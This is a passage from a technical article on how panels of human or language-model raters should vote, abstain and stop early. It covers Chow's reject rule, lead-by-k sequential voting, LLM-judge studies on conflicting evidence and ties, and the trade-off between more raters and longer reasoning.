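| 3 | 85.7% | 0.47 | 0.0540 |
| 5 | 57.7% | 0.04 | 0.0777 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.001 | 0.1140 |

Raising the required lead from one vote to three makes the panel abstain on 14.3% of items, and it would have got a fifth of those wrong. Raising the lead to five makes it abstain on another 28.0%, but it would have got only 1.5% of those wrong, so the hospital would be paying the pharmacist to confirm verdicts that were nearly all correct. Requiring all seven raters to agree costs more than not voting at all.

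These rows also illustrate a general result in Chow's paper, that one can calculate the error rate from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. In principle, a panel could estimate its errors without gold labels by counting the items it decides at each margin and multiplying each count by the chance of error at that margin. The estimate is only as good as those probabilities, which depend on p and on how independent the raters are.

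### Unequal costs and unequal odds

When a false pass costs more than a false fail, the panel can require different leads for the two verdicts. Let A be the cost of a false pass, B the cost of a false fail, and s the probability, given the votes, that the paragraph is sound. Passing it costs (1 − s) · A on average, failing it costs s · B, and abstaining costs a. Comparing the three gives

- pass if s > 1 − a/A,
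- fail if s < a/B,
- abstain in between.

There is a gap between the two limits only if a is less than AB/(A + B). When A and B are both 1, this gives the earlier limit of 0.5.

With the costs from the earlier example, a false pass costs 1.8 and a false fail costs 0.2. Half the paragraphs are faulty, and abstention still costs 0.1. To pass, a paragraph needs odds of more than 17 to one in its favour. A lead of two votes gives only 16 to one, so a pass needs a lead of three. Any lead is enough for a fail. The best panel now has five raters. It passes a paragraph on four or five pass votes, fails it on two or fewer, and refers it to the pharmacist when "pass" leads by three to two. The total is 0.0496 per paragraph, compared with 0.0540 for the best panel without the pharmacist.

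That is also the total for the best panel in the table above, where both errors carry a penalty of 1. The totals match because a "fail" in the earlier example carried a low penalty and served the same purpose as an abstention. The panel in that example failed every paragraph with a close vote. Half of those paragraphs were sound, and failing each sound one added a penalty of 0.2, so the average penalty for a close vote was 0.1.

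The required leads also differ when good outputs are more common than bad ones. If 95% of paragraphs are sound and each type of error has a loss of 1, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a pass. The panel should then pass a paragraph even on a tied vote, refer it when "fail" leads by one, two or three, and fail it only when "fail" leads by four or more.

All of these limits assume correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are off. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this works better on satellite-type images of land. A panel of overly lenient raters has a similar problem, since its "pass" verdicts are less reliable than you would expect from the margin and its "fail" verdicts are more reliable. Setting separate leads for "pass"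 and "fail" can correct for this even if the two errors are equally serious.

### When a rater answers "cannot tell"

A panel abstains when its votes don't justify a verdict. One rater's "cannot tell" is a vote that the panel must decide how to count, not an abstention by the panel. If raters say "cannot tell" equally often on sound and faulty paragraphs, it carries no information and the panel can leave it out of the margin. If they say it on 30% of faulty paragraphs and 10% of sound ones, each "cannot tell" cuts the odds that the paragraph is sound to a third of their previous value, while a "fail" from a rater with p = 0.8 cuts them to a quarter.

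"Cannot tell" may be the right answer. If a leaflet gives two different doses, a summary that repeats one of them is neither clearly right nor wrong. The grading scheme might include a label such as "the evidence conflicts" for such cases, and a rater who passes or fails the summary would then be making a mistake.

Language models often give a definite verdict when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) check claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, against evidence that human annotators had collected. Each model could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence", and the panel decided by majority vote. The panel answered "supports" or "refutes" on 28 (18.7%) of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. One of these was that face masks cause hypoxia,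 a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The prompt had strongly discouraged this error. It listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. Under the same prompt, four newer models working individually made the error on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. When Xu cut the instructions down to the four labels with a short explanation of each, their error rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

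The models could often detect the conflict. Xu showed them the same claims and evidence again and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra detected the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Raters given a "cannot tell" option may therefore not use it, even when they can detect that the evidence conflicts.

Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's 28 errors. In 14 of them, all three judges agreed on the wrong answer, so requiring a wider margin would not have prevented the error. Unanimity is weak evidence if the raters share a bias. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. A stricter voting rule could prevent errors of this second kind, and Xu tried one in which a single vote for "conflicting" blocks a verdict of "supports" or "refutes".

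| | Majority vote | One "conflicting" vote blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Coverage (all claims on which the panel took a side) | 39.6% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supports or refutes | 78% | 67% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. In Xu's sample of 285 claims, the blocking rule withdrew 26 verdicts, of which 15 (58%) were wrong and 11 right, so the rule helps if an abstention is less than 0.58 times as bad as a wrong verdict. But Xu deliberately filled more than half of the sample with conflicting claims, which make up only 38 of the 500 claims in the dataset's development set. If the rates carried over to that set, the rule would withdraw about 47 correct verdicts on clear claims to prevent about three wrong ones on conflicting claims.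 Letting one dissenter block a verdict makes sense for items already flagged as disputed, but much less sense for a general stream of items.

A confidence threshold high enough to stop most of the panel's errors on conflicting claims would also stop many correct verdicts. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly judged a clear one.

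The gold labels here are shaky. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims and agreed on the label for only ten, and there was no claim that both considered conflicting. Xu therefore treats all the rates as measures of agreement with the dataset, and has no human-confirmed figure for how often models override a real conflict.

### Ties and the price of abstaining

Some language models tend to favour the first answer they see when comparing two, so operators often collect votes with the answers in both orders. A model that always picks the first answer will then split its votes evenly, and adding more votes in both orders won't break the tie.

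The tie rule can matter more than the setting an operator is trying to test. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, affects four-vote panels. Each panel consisted of four runs of one model, using two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, they formed 320 such panels at each temperature, covering 40 items. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made single runs more repeatable but raised the share of two-to-two ties from 19.06% to 38.75%.

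When the panel abstained on ties, and an abstention counted as a failure to give the right answer, lowering the temperature reduced accuracy by an estimated 1.88 percentage points. When a coin flip broke the ties, lowering the temperature raised accuracy by 7.97 points. The votes were the same in both cases, so the 9.84-point difference comes entirely from the tie rule. It equals half the increase in ties because a coin is right half the time. The size of this difference is uncertain (95% interval 1.68 to 18.01 points), and neither accuracy change is clearly different from zero. A second model, Gemma4-31B-IT, produced only slightly more ties at the lower temperature, and changing the tie rule shifted its result by 0.47 points.

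The order of the answers explains most of Qwen's ties. Across five sets of votes at temperature 0, Qwen picked the first-shown answer all four times in 905 of 929 ties.

Accuracy alone hides the benefit of those abstentions, which is that many of them replace wrong verdicts. With the panel abstaining on ties, the lower temperature cut wrong verdicts by 12.8 points and raised abstentions by 14.7. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the expected loss per item changes by

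−0.128 + 0.147c.

The lower temperature is better when this is negative, which happens for any c below 0.872. By Chow's rule, an operator should toss a coin on ties once c exceeds 0.5, so the estimate favours the lower temperature at every c for which abstaining on a tie makes sense. The statistical support is limited to c below 0.165, where the interval that Feng and colleagues calculate excludes zero. At the hospital's c of 0.1, which is within that range, the estimated saving is 0.113 per item.

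### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

The required leads in the tables depend on knowing p and on the raters being independent. An operator who has some human-labelled items can choose a threshold without either assumption. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for language models that judge which of two outputs is better. The operator picks a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. The method then finds a confidence threshold that has a stated probability (90% in their experiments) of meeting the target on the items the judge decides.

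They measure confidence by simulating a panel of annotators. They prompt one model several times, each time with example judgments from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it assigns to each output. Confidence is the highest of these averages, and it is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

To set the threshold, the method starts with a very strict one and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the labelled items that clear it. From that count it calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is within the target, the method lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the test, and it keeps the last threshold before the first failure. Using an upper limit allows for the possibility that the count was low by chance. If 200 labelled items clear the threshold and the target is 90% agreement, the judge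 may disagree with the human majority on at most 14 of them, rather than the 20 that 10% would allow. With no disagreements, it takes at least 22 items to pass the test.

The safety margin made a large difference in practice. Jung and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 labelled items, over 1,000 random splits of the data. It met the target in 90.8% of the splits and gave verdicts on 55.7% of items. When they instead treated GPT-4's confidence as accurate and accepted any verdict above 0.9, coverage was 89.6%, but only 42.0% of runs met the target. When they chose the threshold at which observed disagreement was just below 10%, with no margin for luck, 47.5% of runs met the target and coverage was 57.7%, only two points higher than with the margin.

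When a cheap model in this system isn't confident about an item, the item goes to a stronger model rather than straight to a person. The system abstains only if the strongest model is unsure too. On a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of items, and GPT-4, the most expensive of its three models, made only 17.5% of the judgments.

Using more simulated annotators increased coverage only slightly. The results below are for the same conversations, with cost relative to judging every item once with GPT-4.

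| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.655 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.849 |

Going from one run per model to five made the system more than four times as expensive and added 2.3 points of coverage. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as giving a wrong verdict, that gain is worth very little. A single run per model may therefore be enough for an operator who already has a calibrated threshold.

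The guarantee holds only if the labelled items are a random sample from the same source as the items the system will judge later. A hospital that calibrates on leaflets for painkillers has no guarantee for leaflets on chemotherapy. Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on the outputs of some chatbots and tested it on the outputs of others. It still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This was a fairly mild change, since both sets of outputs came from the same collection of conversations, so the result is little evidence that the guarantee would hold for a new subject or kind of task.

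The guarantee is also an average over all the system's verdicts. This leaves a serious gap in pass-or-fail grading, because a judge that confidently passes everything meets a 90% target when 95% of paragraphs are sound. The hospital could close the gap by calibrating "pass" and "fail" verdicts separately and setting a much stricter target for passes, but it would need more labels. A sample of 500 paragraphs would contain only about 25 faulty ones, barely more than the 22 "fail" verdicts that the test requires even when all of them are correct.

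## Collecting votes one at a time and stopping early

A fixed panel collects all its votes even when the first few already determine the verdict. In the nine-rater panel that must always decide, the verdict is certain once five raters agree, so the hospital could collect votes one at a time and stop at that point without changing any verdict. The panel would then need 6.2 votes on average, which would cut the total cost per paragraph from 0.0646 to 0.0506.

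Stopping when one answer reaches five votes is still a poor rule. It treats five to nothing and five to four alike, although the odds that the leading answer is right depend only on the size of its lead. The hospital should instead collect votes until one answer leads by some number k, however many votes that takes.

### The lead-by-k rule

Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, in which every rater votes the other way and the wrong answer ends k ahead. If the original sequence has h right votes and h − k wrong ones, its probability is p^h · q^(h−k), and its mirror image has probability p^(h−k) · q^h. The original is therefore (p/q)^k times as likely. This is true of every such pair, so a right verdict is (p/q)^k times as likely as a wrong one. One answer is certain to gain the required lead eventually, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and

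P(right verdict) = p^k / (p^k + q^k).

The average number of votes follows from how the lead moves. Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability p and down by one with probability q, a movement of p − q on average. The final lead is k if the verdict is right and −k if it is wrong, which averages k · (p^k − q^k)/(p^k + q^k). By a result known as Wald's equation, the average final lead equals the average number of votes times the average movement per vote. Dividing gives

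average votes = (k/(p − q)) · (p^k − q^k)/(p^k + q^k).

The rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares two hypotheses, such as "the paragraph is sound" and "the paragraph is faulty". After each observation, it divides the probability of all the observations so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and it stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. If raters are equally accurate on sound and faulty paragraphs, each vote multiplies or divides the ratio by p/q, so each limit corresponds to a required lead in votes. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

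In both formulas, p is the probability that each vote on a given item is correct, so average accuracy can be used for p only if accuracy is the same on every item. A model that votes correctly every time on four fifths of the items and incorrectly every time on the rest would reach a lead of four after four votes on every item, but a fifth of its verdicts would be wrong.

### What early stopping saves

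At p = 0.8, stopping at a lead of three gives the right verdict 98.5% of the time and takes 4.8 votes on average. A fixed panel needs 11 raters to be as accurate. The table compares lead-by-k rules with the best fixed panels at the hospital's prices.

| Rule | Average votes | No verdict | Wrong verdicts, % of all items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine raters, must decide | 9 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.0646 |
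| Seven raters, abstain unless five agree | 7 | 14.3% | 0.5 | 0.0540 |
| Stop at a lead of 2 | 2.9 | 0% | 5.9 | 0.0735 |
| Stop at a lead of 3 | 4.8 | 0% | 1.5 | 0.0396 |
| Stop at a lead of 4 | 6.6 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.0370 |
| Stop at a lead of 5 | 8.3 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.0426 |

A lead of four votes is best. It costs 43% less than the best fixed panel that must decide and 31% less than the best one that can abstain, and it never needs the pharmacist. Raising the lead from three to four adds 0.0088 to the cost of votes and cuts the cost of errors by 0.0115. Raising it from four to five adds almost as much to the cost of votes but cuts the cost of errors by only 0.0029.

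The first four raters agree on about 41% of paragraphs, so the hospital stops there and uses the votes it saves on the contested ones. The rule also collects more votes if the hospital has overestimated its raters' accuracy. If they are right only 70% of the time, the hospital collects an average of 9.3 votes per paragraph without anyone changing the setting, and 96.7% of its verdicts are right.

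With the earlier costs of 1.8 for a false pass and 0.2 for a false fail, and half the paragraphs faulty, the best rule passes a paragraph once pass votes lead by four and fails it once fail votes lead by two. It takes 4.7 votes on average and costs 0.0329 per paragraph, compared with 0.0496 for the best fixed panel with the pharmacist's help.

### A cap on the number of votes

Under these assumptions, the hospital should never abstain on a paragraph. A tie after 20 votes leaves it in the same position as before the first vote, with an expected further cost of 0.0370, while abstaining would cost 0.1. The hospital may still need a cap because the budget is limited, someone is waiting for the verdict, or the raters are so evenly divided on this item that more votes won't help. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017), which applies Wald's test to labels from paid online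 workers, gives a limit of ten labels per object as an example.

With a cap, any item that hasn't reached the required lead by the last vote becomes an abstention. For a lead of four, the results are:

| Cap | Average votes | No verdict | Total cost | Total cost if a lead of 2 is enough at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8 | 17.8% | 0.0502 | 0.0447 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 5.3% | 0.0409 | 0.0393 |
| 16 | 6.5 | 1.6% | 0.0381 | 0.0377 |
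| 20 | 6.6 | 0.5% | 0.0373 | 0.0372 |

The last column uses Chow's rule for the unresolved items, so a lead of two is enough for a verdict once no more votes are available. Even with a cap of eight votes, the loss is 0.0447, compared with 0.0550 for a fixed panel of eight that can abstain.

The cap matters most on evenly divided items. If each vote on an item is as likely to be wrong as right, reaching a lead of k takes k² votes on average. A lead of four therefore takes an average of 16 votes, and about a quarter of such items need more than 20. The resulting verdict is no better than a coin toss. With a cap of 12, 47% of these items go to the pharmacist, compared with 5% of the items on which raters are right 80% of the time. The cap therefore sends her many of the items that most need her, but the other 53% of evenly divided items still get a coin-toss verdict.

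### Delay and parallel votes

A fixed panel can vote all at once, whereas reaching a lead of four takes 6.6 rounds on average if each rater waits for the one before. The hospital can avoid most of that delay by collecting votes in batches. Fewer than four votes cannot produce a lead of four, so it can collect the first four together. After that, it can collect as many votes as the leading answer still needs to lead by four. For example, if "pass" leads by three to one, it asks two more raters. This uses the same votes as the one-at-a-time rule but takes just over two rounds on average.

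*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for language models, typically making two or three calls at a time. Human raters are harder to schedule, so a hospital that has to book three pharmacists in advance may well prefer a fixed panel. But if the hospital has many paragraphs to grade, raters can work on others while one is waiting for its next vote, so the method delays individual verdicts more than the work as a whole.

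### Votes on an answer

Most tests of early stopping with language models use votes to choose an answer rather than to grade one. In a method called self-consistency, an operator asks a model the same question many times and uses the most common answer. There are usually many possible answers and nobody knows p in advance, so the stopping rule has to estimate from the votes how dominant the leading answer is.

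*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called Adaptive-Consistency. It at first assumes that every split between the two leading answers is equally likely. After each vote, it calculates the probability that the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up, and it stops when this probability exceeds 95%, or at 40 votes. By that formula, four votes to none are enough, but with one dissent it takes six to one, and with two it takes eight to two. The required lead grows because p is unknown, as in Romeijn and Atkinson's analysis.

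Across 17 datasets and three models, Adaptive-Consistency needed 3.3 times fewer votes on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, votes fell from 40 to 10.0 and accuracy from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, still needed 21.7 votes.

Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) report similar savings for a later method, *CGES*, which also uses the model's confidence in each answer. It cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points. The savings may not carry over to other settings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, tested several rules on the same stored answers from Qwen2.5-7B. CGES needed 11 of 16 votes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 15 on the harder MATH set. A much simpler rule, which stops when three votes in a row agree, needed 4.3 and 6.0. Both rules matched the accuracy of all 16 votes,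 88.8% on GSM8K and 73.8% on MATH.

*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) measures how often stopping early changes the output by replaying 2,000 sets of 16 votes on multiple-choice exam questions. Stopping only when one answer has more than half of the 16 votes saves 22% of calls and can't change the result. Adaptive-Consistency's rule, at its usual 95% threshold, saves 41% of calls and changes 0.3% of outputs. Guaranteeing an identical result therefore means giving up nearly half of that saving to avoid changing about one output in 300.

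Liu and colleagues' own rule, BARS, can also abstain. It does so when the votes collected so far suggest that the budget won't be enough to separate the leading answer from the runner-up. On 80 questions from each dataset, it gave these results:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average votes, out of 16 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Coverage | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
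| Questions withheld | 15 | 40 |
| Withheld questions that all 16 votes would have got right | 10 | 26 |

About two thirds of the withheld answers were right, so abstaining was worthwhile only if an abstention was less than about a third as bad as a wrong answer. At the hospital's ratio of a tenth, abstaining would be worthwhile on both datasets. The samples are small, and Liu and colleagues note that the gains in accuracy are not statistically established.

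### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious use of the lead-by-k rule, which it calls "first-to-ahead-by-k" voting. Its system used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and each one depends on the last. For each move, the system collected proposals from separate runs of the model until one led by three votes, so these were again votes on an answer rather than on a grade.

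If each vote is right with probability p, all s moves are right with probability

(1 + (q/p)^k)^(−s).

Suppose a single run errs once in a thousand moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short responses. Without voting, the system would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves. A lead of two would give it a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per move.

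The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. It made the first three calls for each move in parallel, and these accounted for nearly all the cost. One move took 18 rounds, which would be extremely unlikely if every move were equally easy. The system also discarded overly long or badly formatted responses, after tests showed that these were often wrong and that the model tended to err repeatedly on the same moves.

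The prompt gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it correctly for each vote. The result is therefore good evidence for the arithmetic when p is high on every item, but it doesn't show that voting works as well on matters of judgement.

### Stopping rules with guarantees

Checking the votes after every call gives a lucky run more chances to look like a real lead. Lee and colleagues criticise Adaptive-Consistency for ignoring this, and apply Wald's test to the two leading answers instead. With o3-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, their method used 86% fewer tokens than collecting 40 votes, and accuracy was 66.7% instead of 68.2%. Adaptive-Consistency used 70% fewer tokens, with 67.2% accuracy. Part of the extra saving arises because Lee and colleagues deliberately accept weak evidence that no answer dominates as a reason to stop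 sampling.

Other recent methods limit the chance of a false certificate no matter when the operator stops. One is the Martingale Majority Certificate of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), described in *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026). According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), this method certifies that one answer has an absolute majority. That is too strict for some questions, since an answer the model gives 40% of the time may be far ahead of every other answer. *CITE* (2026) therefore certifies only that an answer is more common than any other.

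These guarantees require many votes because they don't assume a known p. Liu and colleagues calculate how many votes the certified version of BARS needs at an error limit of 5%. If the model gives the leading answer 60 percentage points more often than the runner-up, as with two answers and p = 0.8, certification takes at least 382 votes. A hospital that knew p would need a lead of three votes, which takes 4.8 votes on average. The comparison is a little unfair, since the certificate allows for up to ten answers and establishes that the gap is at least ten points. Even so, an operator with a small budget will get far more from a good estimate of p than from a guarantee that doesn't use one.

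As Liu and colleagues point out, the guarantees also concern only the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

### Votes that grade an answer

Grading usually has only two possible verdicts, so the lead-by-k formulas fit it more directly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, analyse such decisions, including whether to accept a generated answer or run a piece of code. In their model, each rater has a price, a response time, and a known accuracy for each of the two possible correct answers. The system stops collecting votes when the probability of error falls below a set limit. They prove that when each vote carries only weak evidence, the best fixed design costs four times as much as the best sequential one. At p = 0.8 the advantage is smaller. To reach 98.5% accuracy, a fixed design needs 11 votes and a sequential one needs 4.8 on average.

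Abraham, Alonso and colleagues designed earlier stopping rules for human graders in *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014). Their rules use scores of online workers' past performance to determine, after each answer, whether to ask one more worker.

Researchers have also studied how to divide a fixed number of calls to a model grader among many items. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more calls to items on which the model's scores vary more. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a similar idea on 100 chatbot responses, with simulated calls to two model judges. The aim was to count the responses that a judge would give the top grade more than 75% of the time. Using the results so far to choose which response to grade next was as accurate as dividing the calls equally, with 81–88% fewer calls.

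That saving depended on a suitable statistical model of the grades. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave some responses a mix of very high and very low grades, with few in between. A model that assumed a single typical grade for each response fitted these grades badly, and the adaptive method used most of its calls on those responses. With that model, the method's 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13–23% of runs.

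## More raters or more thought per rater

In every plan so far, the raters' accuracy was fixed and the operator chose only how many votes to collect. But the same money can pay for better votes. A pharmacist can spend ten minutes on a paragraph instead of two, and a language model can reason at length before it votes. The raters can also discuss the paragraph before the panel decides. Longer thought may make a rater more accurate without affecting anyone else's vote, whereas a discussion can change several votes at once.

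### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the hospital can pay for nine minutes of rating per paragraph, and a rater is right 65% of the time after one minute, 75% after three and 85% after nine. The probability of a correct verdict is 0.828 with nine raters spending one minute each, 0.844 with three raters spending three minutes each, and 0.850 with one rater spending all nine minutes, so the three plans are almost equally good.

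The trade-off follows from how far the average vote count lies above the halfway line. With n independent raters, the number of correct votes averages np and has a standard deviation of √(npq). A majority needs more than n/2 correct votes, so the average clears the line by n(p − 0.5) votes. Measured in standard deviations, that is

√n · (p − 0.5) / √(pq).

When p is close to one half, √(pq) is almost constant, so the majority's accuracy depends only on √n · (p − 0.5). Doubling the number of raters multiplies √n by about 1.41, which has the same effect as multiplying p − 0.5 by that factor. For example, 100 raters at 52% do about as well as 50 raters at 52.8%.

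As p moves further from one half, √(pq) shrinks and the rule undervalues accurate raters. In the three plans, √n · (p − 0.5) is 0.45, 0.43 and 0.35, yet the single rater comes out slightly ahead. The rule also undervalues accuracy at the hospital's usual prices. If a more careful vote costs 0.01 instead of 0.005, the rule implies that accuracy must rise from 80% to 92% to justify the expense, but the full cost calculation puts the break-even point at about 88%, with five careful raters replacing nine quick ones.

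The choice between more thought per rater and more raters therefore depends on how fast accuracy rises with effort. Suppose the effort per rater is a · (p − 0.5)^b, where a and b are constants. If b is 2, doubling p − 0.5 takes four times the effort. The same total effort could instead support four times as many raters, which would double √n, so by the rule the two options are equally good. A few careful raters are better if b is below 2, and more raters are better if b is above 2.

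Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020), in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, find the same dividing line in a setting where a whole population shares the cost of its committee's research and each committee member chooses how much to do. They prove that a committee of one is the most accurate when b is 2 or less. When b is above 2 and information is expensive enough, a sufficiently large committee does better. A committee of three beats a single member if b is above about 2.71 and information is expensive enough. Dividing a fixed budget among raters with p near one half gives the same 2.71 threshold.

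Accuracy can also fall as a panel grows because the operator has less time to train and brief each rater. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, call this the "quality-versus-quantity dilemma". They drop Condorcet's assumption that accuracy stays the same at every size, and give criteria and an algorithm for choosing the size of a team that becomes less competent as it grows. For equally accurate, independent raters, the binomial formula shows how much accuracy a panel can afford to lose. Each of these panels is right 89.6% of the time:

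| Raters | Accuracy each rater needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 75.0% |
| 7 | 71.8% |
| 9 | 69.6% |

Going from three raters to five is a mistake if it lowers each rater's accuracy by more than five percentage points, as is going from seven to nine if the drop is more than about two.

### Longer reasoning in model judges

For language models, an operator can measure both sides of this trade-off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come close to comparing them at equal computation in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses, and showed every pair in both orders. Each model judged with and without writing out its reasoning first. They also tried "n-best aggregation" of answers without reasoning, which took three times the computation of a single answer.

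The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-4B. The column for independent votes is a calculation from the binomial formula.

| Task | One answer, no reasoning | n-best, no reasoning (3 times the cost) | Three independent votes, calculated | One answer with reasoning | Relative cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 1.47 |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 64.9% | 78.8% | 1.87 |
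| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 93.3% | 87.7% | 1.50 |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 86.6% | 96.1% | 2.45 |

Averaged over the four tasks, n-best added 0.9 percentage points and reasoning added 10.5, even though reasoning was cheaper on every task. On the hard chat and reasoning tasks, reasoning would have improved results more than even three independent votes. On the other two, independent votes would have improved them more, but extra answers from the same model were far from independent.

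Even with reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest judge, was right on fewer than half of the hard chat and safety comparisons, so more votes from it would only make a wrong majority more likely. Reasoning also wasn't always the best use of money. On safety, giving Qwen3-4B a written rubric instead raised its accuracy to 95.3% at 1.26 times the basic cost.

These are small models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with and without reasoning across several benchmarks and model sizes. It finds that larger models have less room to improve because they already judge well without reasoning, and that the largest gains come on tasks that themselves require reasoning.

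Anyone who turns reasoning on must also choose how much to allow. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters became more accurate on RewardBench as the limit on their reasoning rose. Part of that improvement may be because low limits cut the model off before it has finished. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares the default and low settings for reasoning effort in recent models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a task of classifying accuracy, the judges were right 96.5% of the time at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one. On ambiguous items, they scored about 64% at both settings. For judges like these, the low setting frees money for other uses with almost no loss of accuracy.

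Very long reasoning can be a sign that a rater has made a mistake. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models check mathematical solutions step by step. One 14-billion-parameter model's correct checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Its incorrect checks clustered at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, often because the model repeated itself or never reached a verdict. Hard solutions probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that a shorter limit would help. But training on 1,000 examples of good checks greatly reduced the repetition, and the trained checker beat an untrained judge with the same token budget by 7.2% on a subset of the ProcessBench benchmark.

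When waiting time is limited, taking several votes can be better than having one rater reason for longer, even if longer reasoning makes better use of tokens, because the votes can run in parallel. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) finds that many short runs can be more accurate than longer reasoning for the same waiting time. It tested problem solving, though, and the best way to choose among solutions may not carry over to grading.

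An operator can find out which option works better by testing both on a few hundred labelled items. If reasoning triples the cost of a vote, the fair comparison is between the accuracy of one vote with reasoning and the measured accuracy of a majority of three votes without it. The binomial formula would overestimate the majority's accuracy, since the three votes usually share mistakes.

### Discussion among simulated jurors

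Discussion lets raters share their reasons, which a vote count leaves out. If one pharmacist notices that the leaflet states the dose per kilogram of body weight, her "fail" is only one vote, but her reason might convince everyone else. Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated this kind of exchange in *Inquiry and Deliberation in Judicial Systems* (2016) to find the best size for a jury.

Each simulated juror starts with a degree of belief that the defendant is guilty and with estimates of how reliable their own memory and notes are and how reliable each of the other jurors is. In each round, a juror may consult their memory, which gives them a reason for or against guilt, and may then announce that reason to the whole jury. On average, two thirds of a juror's reasons support the correct verdict, but this share varies between jurors.

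Each juror who hears a reason uses Bayes' theorem to update both their belief in guilt and their trust in the speaker. They consider only whether the reason supports guilt or innocence and who gave it, not what it says. A juror who thinks a colleague is usually wrong will treat that colleague's reasons as evidence for the opposite side. After 15 rounds the jurors vote, each choosing to convict only if they are more than 90% sure of guilt.

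Angere and colleagues gave each outcome a value: 1 for convicting a guilty defendant, 8 for acquitting an innocent one, −1 for acquitting a guilty one, −10 for convicting an innocent one, and 0 for no verdict. They assumed that 80% of defendants are guilty, so a perfect jury would average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. They then ran a million juries of each size. Under simple majority rule, the average value for n jurors was roughly

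J(n) = 2.4 − 1.1753 · e^(−0.215n).

Each added juror closes about 19% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The gap is about 0.95 with one juror, 0.09 with 12 and 0.05 with 15, so further jurors can add very little. Larger juries do better partly because every juror hears all the reasons the others announce. Discussion also tends to strengthen opinions, which pushes more jurors past the 90% needed to convict.

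If each juror costs c, the total value is V(n) = J(n) − nc. Setting its derivative to zero gives

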